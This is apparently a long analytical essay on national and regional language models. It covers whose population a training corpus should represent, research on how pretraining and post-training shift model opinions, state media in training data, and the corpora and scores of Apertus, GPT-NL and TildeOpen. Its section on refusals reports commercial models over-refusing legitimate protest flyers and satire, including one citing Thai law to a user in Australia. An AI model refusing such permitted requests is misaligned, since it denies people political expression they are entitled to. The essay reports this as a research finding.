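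### Cases that strain the target

Aiming at the people of one jurisdiction doesn't settle how to divide a corpus among them. Taiwan has speakers of Mandarin, Taiwanese, Hakka and a number of Indigenous languages. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs has added about 20 million tokens of Hakka material to its collection, according to *MODA's Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Has Added 20 Million Tokens*. That is less than 2% of the collection's size in May. Whether it is too little depends on whether the aim is proportional match or coverage. The farmer near Aberdeen lives in two jurisdictions, Scotland and the United Kingdom, and Doric would have a much larger proportional share of a Scottish corpus than of a British one.

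Many languages cross borders. Far more people speak Lao, or something very close to it, in north-eastern Thailand than in Laos, so a corpus made only for Laos would leave out most of the people it could help. Fulcrum describes a joint project in Latin America, where 60 institutions in 15 countries are developing a model called Latam-GPT. A state can also use a shared language to gain influence. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, an essay for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, reports that in 2022 Spain allocated €1 billion over five years to language technology, with the explicit aim of dominating AI services in Latin America. Under that plan, Spain would pay for a model used by people in about twenty other countries, who would have no vote on it.

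The people who vote in a country, the people who live there and the people its decisions affect are three different populations. An Estonian nurse in Helsinki can vote in Estonia's elections, but her rent and taxes come under Finnish law, so a model designed for Estonia's residents would serve her badly. A Syrian who has worked in Tallinn for ten years needs a model that knows Estonian law, but can't vote for the parliament that pays for it. A vote can't settle which of the three populations should decide, because someone would first have to choose who votes in it.

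Some minorities may prefer that nobody build the model. No government funded a model fluent in Romani, and Kayser-Bril reports fears that such a model could help police eavesdrop on Roma people. Even checking a model for bias requires sensitive records. The amended AI Act lets providers process ethnicity data for this purpose under strict conditions, including that no other data would do and that they delete the data afterwards. These conditions may not reassure a group that the police already watch closely.

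A developer who targets one jurisdiction also assumes that people agree on the jurisdictions. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported that CKIP-Llama had answered that Taiwan belonged to China. This is Beijing's official position, and Chinese rules forbid AI output that undermines national unity. A Chinese developer would represent the institutions of the People's Republic by including the claim that Taiwan belongs to China, while a Taiwanese developer would represent Taiwan's by leaving it out.

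The target also blurs the difference between a state's institutions and its people. The law sets the date of National Day, so a model for Taiwan should answer 10 October even if some residents would prefer another date. But the law doesn't determine whether residents feel Chinese. According to opinion polls, most don't but some do, and a corpus that represented the population's opinions would include both groups.

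### National languages and national models

Governments faced similar problems when they standardised languages. The philosopher Johann Gottfried von Herder wrote in the late 18th century that every nation was one people with its own language. But Kayser-Bril points out that in many cases, including Montenegro's, scholars codified the national language only after the state existed. The state needed a consistent way to tell its population what it had decided. Much of Central Europe had to build dictionaries from scratch, and Estonia's etymological dictionary dates only from 2013.

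Governments now spend much more on text collections. Slovakia has spent about €30,000 a year on its national corpus since 2002, while Estonia spends close to €1 million a year on language resources and Lithuania almost €10 million. In January 2026 the head of Serbia's e-government services announced a national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty".

Governments have usually standardised languages for their own purposes. In the 1930s the Soviet government imposed the Cyrillic alphabet on other languages of the Soviet Union because it considered alphabets that didn't look Russian seditious. A national corpus could also reduce variety, though less visibly. If its makers collect reviewed official prose and label everything else as error, a model will learn that style as the only correct one, and dialect speakers would have to write in official prose to get good answers. Spain's spending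 covers Basque, Catalan, Galician and Valencian as well as Spanish, but Kayser-Bril suspects that one motive is to outdo regional governments that want independence.

Advocates of a jurisdictional target can reply that every other possible decision-maker also erases variety and is harder to remove. A company's filters already drop Doric, and Doric speakers can't vote out the company's data team. Customers can leave a company, but that doesn't help people whose language no company serves. A government that neglects them may lose votes. Taiwan offers some evidence that this accountability can work. A public body there investigated the government's poor supply of training text, published its criticism and named the offices at fault.

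The reply depends on how good the state's elections are, and it doesn't apply to the Soviet case. Even where elections are free, a small linguistic minority can lose every one, which is a reason to give elected regional governments a share in the decisions. The reply is also weaker when ministers have less control over the developer. For example, the conglomerate YTL developed Malaysia's national model, ILMU, and voters can't remove its directors.

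The parallel with national languages is also weaker than it looks, because schools and courts forced people to use the standard language. Lu and colleagues stress that neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires anyone to use its model. Lee, who also worked on TAIDE, defended it similarly, saying that Taiwan could not ban a Chinese chatbot but that "at least people have a choice". A national model that people can ignore adds to the variety of models available. The danger would return if a government made its model the only way to apply for a benefit or sit an exam.

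Voters also have to notice a fault before they can punish anyone for it. Anyone in Taiwan could see that 1 October was wrong. But only a careful comparison of models trained on different text would show that one had become slightly worse at Hakka, or that its answers about a strike had moved slightly toward the cabinet's view.

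## Whether changing the corpus changes whom the model speaks for

All three targets depend on the assumption that changing a corpus changes the opinions a model gives. If that is false, a developer could match a corpus exactly to the people of Taiwan, or to an ideal, and still get a model whose answers represent somebody else. The evidence only partly supports this assumption. Experiments show that changing the training text changes a model's answers, but the answers don't match the proportions in the text, and post-training can amplify or cancel the effect. Comparisons of finished models are weaker evidence because the models differ in much more than their corpora.

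### Correlations with the supply of text

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Columbia University, compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o with the World Values Survey. The survey asks random samples of adults in dozens of countries the same questions about politics, religion and morals. The researchers chose 94 questions and 21 languages, and paired each language with a country. They gave GPT-4o each question in each language and told it to answer as a citizen of the paired country would. They counted an error when its answer, averaged over three runs, was at least 50% above or below the survey average.

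Kazemi and colleagues found that a language's share of the world's websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates between languages. The error rate for the languages with the least online text was more than five times that for the languages with the most. A language with more speakers can have less online text. Hausa has about 54 million native speakers and 0.0001% of websites, while Greek has 13.5 million and 0.5%. For GPT-4-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, website share accounted for 72% of the variance. Kazemi and colleagues think the figure was lower for GPT-4o because OpenAI used new data and methods beyond web scraping.

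The correlation doesn't show that a shortage of text caused the errors, because languages with few websites differ from the others in many ways. Their speakers tend to be poorer, so a company has less commercial reason to test and post-train its model for them. The model may also misread questions in these languages, which would produce wrong answers even if it had learned the country's values perfectly. The model did better in Swahili and Hindi than their web presence predicted, and Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because many people in Kenya and India write in English.

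Some of the largest errors were for Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, all of which the non-profit Freedom House rates "not free". Because of censorship, what people there write online may differ from what they tell an interviewer in private, so more web text might not have helped.

The scoring rule also affects the result. If the survey average is 2 out of 10, an answer of 3 counts as an error, but if the average is 8, an answer of 5 doesn't. Kazemi and colleagues call their 50% threshold arbitrary. At much lower thresholds the model made many errors in nearly every language, and the link with web text was weaker.

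Newer comparisons have found less consistent patterns. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives one reason, which is that a developer's region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation rules all at once. Even so, models don't reliably favour their own region. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with survey answers from China, Slovakia and the United States, and none came closest to the population of its own country. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined which positions models treat as politically neutral when prompted in 16 languages. The languages formed visible clusters, but these matched a standard map of world civilisations hardly better than chance. Across 330 reasonable ways of doing the analysis, the median score was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

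In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined samples of the training corpora directly instead of using websites as a stand-in. They studied three families of open models, including Olmo 3, whose training data don't overlap. Software classified each sampled document by its political leaning and by its stance on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The models' stances correlated with those in the documents at 0.88 on average.

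This is better evidence than a count of websites, but each correlation rests on only eight issues. The corpora's stances also correlate with each other at 0.96, so one model's answers would presumably match another model's corpus nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues state that their results don't show that changing the data would shift a model's behaviour proportionately.

Before much post-training, a model trained on a mostly English corpus can change a text's values when summarising it. Between June and October 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues had an early version of GPT-3 summarise laws, speeches and works of philosophy from several cultures for *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026). More than 93% of the model's training data was in English. Its summary of Australia's firearms policy described the policy as a threat to liberty. It summarised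 a feminist passage by Simone de Beauvoir as dating advice that assumed fixed differences between the sexes, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. Its summaries of United Nations and UNESCO texts preserved the original values better, perhaps because many countries had already negotiated the wording.

Johnson and colleagues call these changes value drift. They chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, and had no otherwise identical model trained on a different corpus to compare it with. The model also changed during the study, since its answers improved noticeably in July. The examples fit the idea that a largely American corpus gives a model American assumptions, but can't prove it.

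### What counts as a match

Most of these studies depend on a measure of how well a model's answers match a population's. Comparing averages, as Kazemi and colleagues did, can hide a minority's views. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 10, 80% of a country's people answer 2 and 20% answer 9. The average is 3.4, although nobody answered 3 or 4.

A better method compares the two full distributions of answers. One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other:

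W = Σ<sub>k</sub> |F(k) − G(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower, and G(k) is the share of the model's answers that are k or lower. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical. The table shows the distance for three hypothetical models.

| How the model answers | Its average | Distance from the country's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 60% of runs, 4 in 40% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
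| Always 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 in 80% of runs, 9 in 20% | 3.4 | 0 |

The model in the top row has the right average but never gives an answer that anyone in the country would give. The model that always answers 2 never gives the minority's answer, yet it scores better on distance than the first. Under the 50% rule of Kazemi and colleagues, none of the three models makes an error.

Even a distance of 0 doesn't show that a model serves the minority. If the 20% who answer 9 all speak one language, the model in the bottom row could answer 2 whenever someone writes in that language and still match the country as a whole. Checking for this requires survey data on each group, which may be limited, since a national sample of 1,000 contains about 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's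 organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language, so people who speak smaller languages may have to answer in another one.

Surveying a model is difficult because its answers can depend on how the questions are worded. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reviews studies in which swapping "agree or disagree" for "disagree or agree" could change the answer. Base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, are especially sensitive to wording.

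Accuracy tests can miss unrepresentative data for a similar reason. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population in which half the people readily call a tweet offensive and half are slower to. They then trained small classifiers on labels for 3,000 tweets, some from a balanced pool of annotators (the people who label training examples) and some from pools with too few people from the first group.

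The skewed pools hardly changed accuracy but damaged calibration, which is how well a model's stated probability matches the share of people who would agree. If 40% of people find a tweet offensive, a well-calibrated model gives it a probability of 0.4. A model that gives 0.2 makes the same yes-or-no decision and has the same accuracy, but it understates the share of people who are offended by half. Calibration suffered more when the two groups' judgements were further apart.

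PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, corrects the balance with a method from survey research. Each group's labels get a weight:

w = (group's share of the population) ÷ (group's share of the annotators)

A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators, which is the inverse of the representation ratio, applied to annotators instead of text. In one simulated pool, the readily offended made up a third of the annotators but half the population, so their weight was 1.5, and the other group's was 0.75. Eckman and colleagues therefore counted each of the readily offended group's labels twice by duplicating it. For offensive language, calibration then matched that of the balanced pool. For hate speech, which annotators reported far less often, the results were unstable, and the correction clearly helped only on tweets that divided opinion.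 The method can only give more weight to annotators a developer already has, so it does nothing for a group with no annotators.

### Fluency without cultural fit

If training on text in a language also gave a model the values of its speakers, a model that became better at Danish should also become more Danish in its opinions. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They compared Google's Gemma models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with three successive OpenAI models. Without naming a country, they asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to report their answers. They then compared the share of imagined people in favour with the real share in survey data.

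For Gemma, greater skill in a language went with a closer match to the population's opinions in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. Danish and Portuguese showed no significant relationship, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched worse. How consistently a model answered the same question predicted its match better than its language skill did. Even the best matches scored only about 0.4 on a scale where 1 means the model ranks topics in exactly the same order of popularity as the population does. A model that overstated support for every topic by the same amount would therefore still score 1.

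Danish and Dutch were useful test cases because most speakers of each live in one country. Rystrøm and colleagues reasoned that if pretraining text determined a model's values, its answers in these languages should resemble local opinion, and if mostly English post-training determined them, its answers should resemble American opinion. The results were mixed, with five of the six models closer to American than to local values in Dutch and three of six in Danish. In Portuguese, for which Brazil supplies a great deal of text, no model was closer to American values. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

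*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) also found that the effect of language varies by model. It compared prompts in English and in the user's own language, with and without the user's country stated. When the country stayed the same, switching from English to the local language moved Anthropic's Claude towards collectivist values, which put the group before the individual, but tended to move Google's Gemini towards personal autonomy. Both companies train on large amounts of multilingual web text, so the difference probably comes partly from what they do afterwards.

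### Post-training can reshape the population

Studies that follow a model through its training stages show that post-training changes whose opinions it gives. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tracked OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers publish each stage. After post-training, its answers matched the World Values Survey better but two other opinion datasets worse, one of them based on American surveys. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that post-training made Meta's Llama more willing to put a user's preferences above local norms, but made models from DeepSeek and Mistral defer to those norms more.

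Post-training also seems to make models less varied. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The gap widened across generations of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites several studies in which post-trained models gave much the same answers whatever kind of person the researchers told them to be. Even if a corpus contains plenty of text from a minority, post-training could still produce a model that rarely speaks as a member of that minority.

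The most controlled evidence on post-training comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. From these, they built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on them.

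On questions the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the training data. If Democrats supplied 70% of the answers, the model typically gave the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time. The effect remained when Liu and colleagues counted the probability of every answer rather than only the most likely one. Proportional training data therefore didn't produce proportional answers, and the smaller group was underrepresented. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the training proportions.

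Whether retraining can undo a slant depends on the method. Retraining a slanted model on a balanced set of sample answers made it even-handed again. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers mostly preserved the slant, unless the new data contained a clear majority from the other group. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for its own attempts, no mixture of data restored balance. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly reports that training on sample answers sets a model's values. The preference data that developers commonly use hardly changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values.

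The corpus still matters, but these results show that a developer who chooses a target population for pretraining has to choose one for post-training too. Slants can spread even without opinionated text. When Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on a slanted model's answers to ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions, the smaller models picked up the slant.

Post-training can also override differences between languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), researchers post-trained two multilingual models towards left-wing or right-wing views, and the models' opinions on most issues shifted by similar amounts in every language tested.

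### Experiments that change the text

The best way to test whether the corpus matters is to change it and hold everything else constant. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in one of the six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They focused on China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes scripts for news stories that many newspapers then print.

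They first looked for this writing in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with scripted news or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the matching documents in the corpus.

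In the experiment, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on government-scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, matched to the scripted stories by topic and date, and a third on ordinary Chinese documents from CulturaX. All three then had the same kind of English post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

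The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the scripting adds to it. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the model trained on ordinary web text answered that it was. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese.

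This is good evidence that pretraining text can change a model's politics. The size of the effect in commercial models is less certain, because the experiment gave a small model a concentrated dose of the text near the end of training. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, one prompted in Chinese and one in English. They picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time.

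They extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. This finding is correlational, but state control of the media explains it more directly than the number of websites would. State control also means that adding text in a language can make a model represent a government better and its people worse. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian text on certain topics, arguing that Russian law suppresses other views.

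In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models from scratch with the same design and training recipe, some only on English and some on English plus one of eight other languages. They then measured where 1,000 English concepts lay between pairs of opposites, such as whether "wedding dress" was closer to red or to white.

The bilingual models placed the concepts differently from the English-only models, and the difference was larger than the chance variation between English-only models. This held when the models were trained on the same amount of English, when they were trained for the same time, and whether or not they were trained on the same English documents. The added language could move a concept in either direction. The experiment isolates the effect of the corpus better than any of the comparisons between commercial models, but it measured associations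 between concepts, not opinions. The models had 310 million parameters and were not post-trained. Adding regional text can also improve a model's knowledge of local culture, as in *Marco-MoE* (2026), but knowing a country's customs is different from giving its people's opinions.

### Refusals to criticise governments

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions at Meta, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* For the study, researchers asked 10 commercial models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. Asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Many readers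 could take these results as further proof that state control affects models through their training data.

The study doesn't identify a cause. The Oversight Board lists slanted training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions and any combination of these as possible causes, and warns that the models' own explanations are unreliable. The opinions the models did give count against state media as the main cause. They were more likely to recommend supporting governments that permit criticism, and they more often advised against protesting in restrictive countries, usually because of the danger to protesters. Models that had learned from official praise would more likely have defended those governments. This pattern looks more like caution learned in post-training, though the models could also have learned it from a corpus full of reports about arrested protesters.

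The Associated Press covered the Oversight Board's study alongside that of Waight and colleagues in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026). The Oversight Board asked its questions in English and mainly counted refusals, while Waight and colleagues compared answers across languages. Asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said it is not generally considered one. Asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on how one defines democracy.

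In China the law is another possible cause. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between bias that models inherit from their data and restrictions the state requires companies to build in. Changing the corpus might reduce the inherited bias, but companies would still have to follow the rules. Outsiders could tell the causes apart more easily if developers released the base version of each model alongside the finished one. If the base model wrote the flyer against the King of Thailand and the finished model refused, the refusal would have come from post-training.

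## What national and regional models chose, and what resulted

Three projects that built models for particular populations have published detailed accounts of their training text, so readers can compare what they intended with what they did. Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. TNO, a public research organisation in the Netherlands, has been developing GPT-NL, a 26-billion-parameter model mainly for Dutch and English, since late 2023 with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Singapore's SEA-LION and Latin America's Latam-GPT are intended for populations in more than one country.

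### Whom they set out to serve

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) presents the Swiss model of the same name as a model for "broader communities of global users" whom other open models neglect. In the talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag, one of the project's leaders, also gives "local values" and independence from foreign suppliers as reasons to build it. Serving global users can conflict with reflecting local values, since the values of Swiss developers are not local to most of the people whose languages the model covers.

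TNO intends GPT-NL for a narrower group, professional users. Its product page, *GPT-NL*, says that foreign models used in Dutch produce little more than translated English data, which suits Dutch contexts and values less well. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) says public services will get the model first. TNO's progress report, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), describes the first trials, which include a chatbot that nearly thirty municipalities use to answer residents, a tool that helps officials write clearer letters, and forensic analysis of seized data. The direct users are therefore organisations, while citizens mostly receive the model's output through them.

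Tilde's developers chose 17 "focus languages", mostly Baltic, Slavic and Finnic, and tried to make the model equally good in all of them. In *TildeOpen LLM* they estimate that nearly 170 million Europeans have a first language that existing models represent only partly or poorly. The 17 also include German and Russian, which are not neglected languages.

Most of the people SEA-LION serves live outside Singapore, which funds it. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, list Filipino, Burmese, Lao, Khmer and Tamil among its languages, and of these only Tamil is an official language of Singapore. Latam-GPT is even less tied to one state, since institutions in 15 countries are building it together and no single parliament is accountable for the result.

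### What they trained on

| | Apertus | GPT-NL | TildeOpen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen in training | 15 trillion | 1.98 trillion | 2 trillion |
| English share | About 60% | 55% | 20% |
| Share in the languages the project stresses | About 40%, in some 1,800 languages | 23%, in Dutch | 36%, in 17 languages |
| Main source | Web pages whose owners have not blocked AI crawlers | Public records, openly licensed or out-of-copyright text, licensed newspapers | Existing collections of web text |
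| Processors | Up to 4,096 | 88 | 768 |

Schlag says the language mix in Apertus reflects the natural distribution of languages on the web, while Hernández-Cano and colleagues present its 40% non-English share as a deliberate increase over other models. Both may be right, because most developers reduce the share of non-English text in their web data. The figure of 1,811 languages is a count of labels in FineWeb2, where many of the smaller collections are largely religious or encyclopaedic text. Post-training covered 149 languages, and the team tested the model in 94.

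The Dutch team had to do much more to raise its language's share. *Training Pipeline* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) lists 549 billion tokens of available text, of which 42% was code, 38% English and only 11% Dutch. The team wanted a quarter of the training text to be Dutch, so it repeated the Dutch text almost seven times in the first of three rounds of training. By the end of the third, the model had trained on that early Dutch text nearly nine times, just under the limit of ten in the UniMax experiments. For a shorter final phase the team planned 35% Dutch and 40% English, but its totals show 19% Dutch and 70% English.

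Tilde's developers repeated text in scarce languages at most 2.5 times and otherwise balanced the languages by changing the mix during training. The model trained on equal amounts of text in every language for the first 7.5% of training and the last 25%. In between, the mix was closer to the languages' natural proportions, to make use of the plentiful text in larger languages. The developers also adjusted the software that splits text into tokens until the same sentence took a similar number of tokens in each focus language. Otherwise a Latvian sentence would take more computation to process than its German equivalent.

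Latvian ended up with 22.9 billion tokens and Polish with 99 billion, although Polish has more than twenty times as many speakers. The allocation favored covering each language over matching its share of speakers. The developers say the training data for EuroLLM, another multilingual European model, was half English and only 9% all the smaller European languages together. But Latgalian, a regional language spoken in Latvia, had only about 10 million tokens of text available, a shortage no training schedule can make up for.

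Money explains part of the difference between the projects. TNO started with €13.5 million and about 25 people. According to slides from GPT-NL (2026), each of its three training rounds ran on 88 processors for about six weeks, for a total of roughly 300,000 processor-hours. TildeOpen used 1.5 million processor-hours, and the larger Apertus model used nearly 9 million, running on 4,096 processors for three months. These comparisons are rough because the chips differ.

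### How permission changes who is represented

The Apertus and GPT-NL teams both respect copyright, but they differ on text whose rights holders have not said whether it may be used. Under EU law, developers may mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. The Apertus team applied this rule retroactively. They checked the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the million English and million non-English websites that contributed the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its text from every crawl since 2013. If they could not find a file, they treated the text as usable. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

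The Apertus rule lets site owners decide whether their pages are used for training, so someone who posts on a forum has no say. It also probably reduces the amount of reliable news, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that accurate outlets are more likely to block AI crawlers. The remaining data over-represents people who post on sites whose owners never thought about AI.

GPT-NL uses only text that its makers have positive permission to use. From Common Crawl, for example, they took only Dutch pages that are in the public domain or carry a permissive licence. Of the model's 61 billion Dutch tokens, the project can republish the 36 billion covered in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*. The other 25 billion or so, mostly newspaper archives, are presumably under licences that forbid republication. Publishers of more than 30 titles supplied the archives in 2025. TNO expected the archives to double the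 amount of high-quality Dutch text (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025). With other late additions, the amount tripled.

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues list examples of their sources and label each as high, medium or low quality. The high-quality sources include national and regional newspapers, texts from a Frisian research institute, and minutes and decisions from about 350 municipalities, provinces and water boards. The medium-quality sources include web pages from a telecoms company and text that software generated from the database Wikidata. The low-quality sources include automatic transcripts of YouTube videos, provincial archives more than a hundred years old, and the records of the Dutch East India Company, in which software misread about 8% of the text. Only the high-quality sources were meant for the final phase.

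The Dutch people represented in GPT-NL's corpus are mainly officials, journalists and academics, along with many people who died long ago. This reflects which texts were legally available, not prejudice on the team's part. Copyright expires with age, governments publish under open terms, and newspapers have a trade association that can sign one contract for all of them. None of this applies to people who write on forums, so a Dutch farmer's online question about why a tractor won't start is missing from the corpus unless the site uses an open licence.

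Even when someone gives permission, it is often not the writer. Publishers licensed their journalists' work. UKB (2025), the association of Dutch university libraries, had a working group draw up conditions for training language models on material in the libraries' collections, including bachelor's and master's theses. Theses would be a rare source of ordinary young people's prose, but librarians as well as students are deciding whether to include them in the training data.

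The suppliers get some power in return, while Dutch speakers who own no archive get no comparable rights. TNO invited the suppliers to join a Content Board and promised them a share of the income. It first planned to let them leave at any time, but found it could not retrain the model for each departure. A supplier who leaves can now either have TNO block its content from the model's answers or keep receiving payment until a new version replaces the old one.

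### GPT-NL against Apertus

In *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a June 2026 post on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, Paul Keller, who favours publicly built AI in Europe, used GPT-NL and Apertus to ask how much performance a model loses when its developers require strict consent for training data. GPT-NL wasn't publicly available, but TNO had published test results in a technical document. Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the Forensic Institute's part of the project until September 2025, had just compared these results with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2. At least two of the three beat GPT-NL on each of four Dutch tests. Keller added the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus to the comparison. It is less than a third of GPT-NL's size and had no special training in Dutch.

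Apertus did better than GPT-NL at factual knowledge, reading comprehension, judging grammar and summarising. The gap was largest in factual knowledge, measured with a Dutch translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means every answer is right, GPT-NL scored 2 and Apertus 41. Keller concluded that GPT-NL is held back by its makers' decision to go well beyond what copyright law requires, not by the law itself.

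He also noted that this was not a controlled experiment. Consent was not the only thing that differed:

- **Amount of training.** Apertus read 15 trillion tokens. At the pace the Dutch team managed, the same training would have taken them about four years, whatever text they were allowed to use.
- **Variety.** GPT-NL read its 549 billion tokens between three and four times on average. Much of that text was code, and the Dutch part came from a few kinds of institution.
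- **The test.** The exam asks for a letter as the answer, and de Oliveira Filho and colleagues describe tests of this kind as a problem for their model.
- **Stage of development.** The figures come from before the Dutch team's post-training, for which it had written only about 10,000 examples of its own.

TildeOpen is close to GPT-NL in scale. It has 30 billion parameters to GPT-NL's 26 billion, and both were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. But Tilde's developers used web collections and had 1.9 trillion tokens of unique text. On translated versions of the same exam, TildeOpen answered 59.9% of the questions correctly, while GPT-NL stayed near or below 25%, the rate for guessing, during training. Tilde used more computing power, and its languages and test software were different, but a small budget can't be the whole explanation for GPT-NL's low scores.

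A shortage of Dutch text can't explain GPT-NL's poor factual knowledge in Dutch. Its 61 billion Dutch tokens are more than the 41.6 billion in TildeOpen's corpus. The model also did badly on factual knowledge in English, scoring 10 on a test about life in the United Kingdom, but it was 90% accurate at telling positive Dutch book reviews from negative ones. It seems to have learned Dutch without learning to answer exam questions.

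GPT-NL may have scored at the level of guessing because it lacks the facts, or because it has them but can't produce them in this format. Its corpus includes 25 years of newspapers, which contain a great many facts, so a lack of facts would be surprising. An experiment by the Apertus team suggests that format can matter a lot. The team gave one partly trained model two versions of the same post-training, one of which left out all data without a clearly permissive licence. With the filtered version, the average score over 13 tests fell from 0.466 to 0.435, and almost the whole drop came from MMLU. On the strictest way of marking MMLU, the score fell from 0.513 to 0.253, about what guessing would give.

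Both models in that experiment were pretrained on the same text, so they presumably learned much the same facts. Excluding text for legal reasons seems to have reduced the model's practice at answering questions more than its knowledge. Something similar could have happened to GPT-NL at a larger scale, because quizzes, study guides and question-and-answer sites are mostly on the open web. This is a guess, and GPT-NL's results after full post-training would help test it.

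The evidence supports a milder form of Keller's conclusion. Honouring opt-outs removes little training data by volume, and Apertus shows that a model trained this way can be usable. Requiring permission in advance probably explains a good part of GPT-NL's weakness, but the budget and the test format explain some of it too. GPT-NL's proponents could reply that the model was also meant to pay the people who wrote its text. Wolters Kluwer's contributor asks in the second part of his post whether they will be paid. The suppliers' income depends on customers, so a weak model would earn them little.

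### How the others scored

Apertus is among the best models whose makers publish everything, including the training data. It does less well against open-weight models, whose makers publish the finished model but not the data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report averages over several tests in each category:

| Model | General knowledge | Cultural knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 56.4 | 58.6 | 40.4 |
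| EuroLLM 9B | 51.6 | 54.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8 | 58.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 61.8 | 61.5 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.6 | 69.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.0 | 65.9 | 71.8 |

The cultural column, which covers knowledge of many countries and includes a test about Switzerland, matters most here. The small Apertus model roughly ties with Llama, but the large one scores eight points below Llama and also trails a Chinese model with less than half as many parameters. Training on far more languages did not, by itself, produce a model that knows more about the places where people speak them. The mathematics gap is easier to explain, because the Apertus team had not yet done the reinforcement learning that most of its rivals had.

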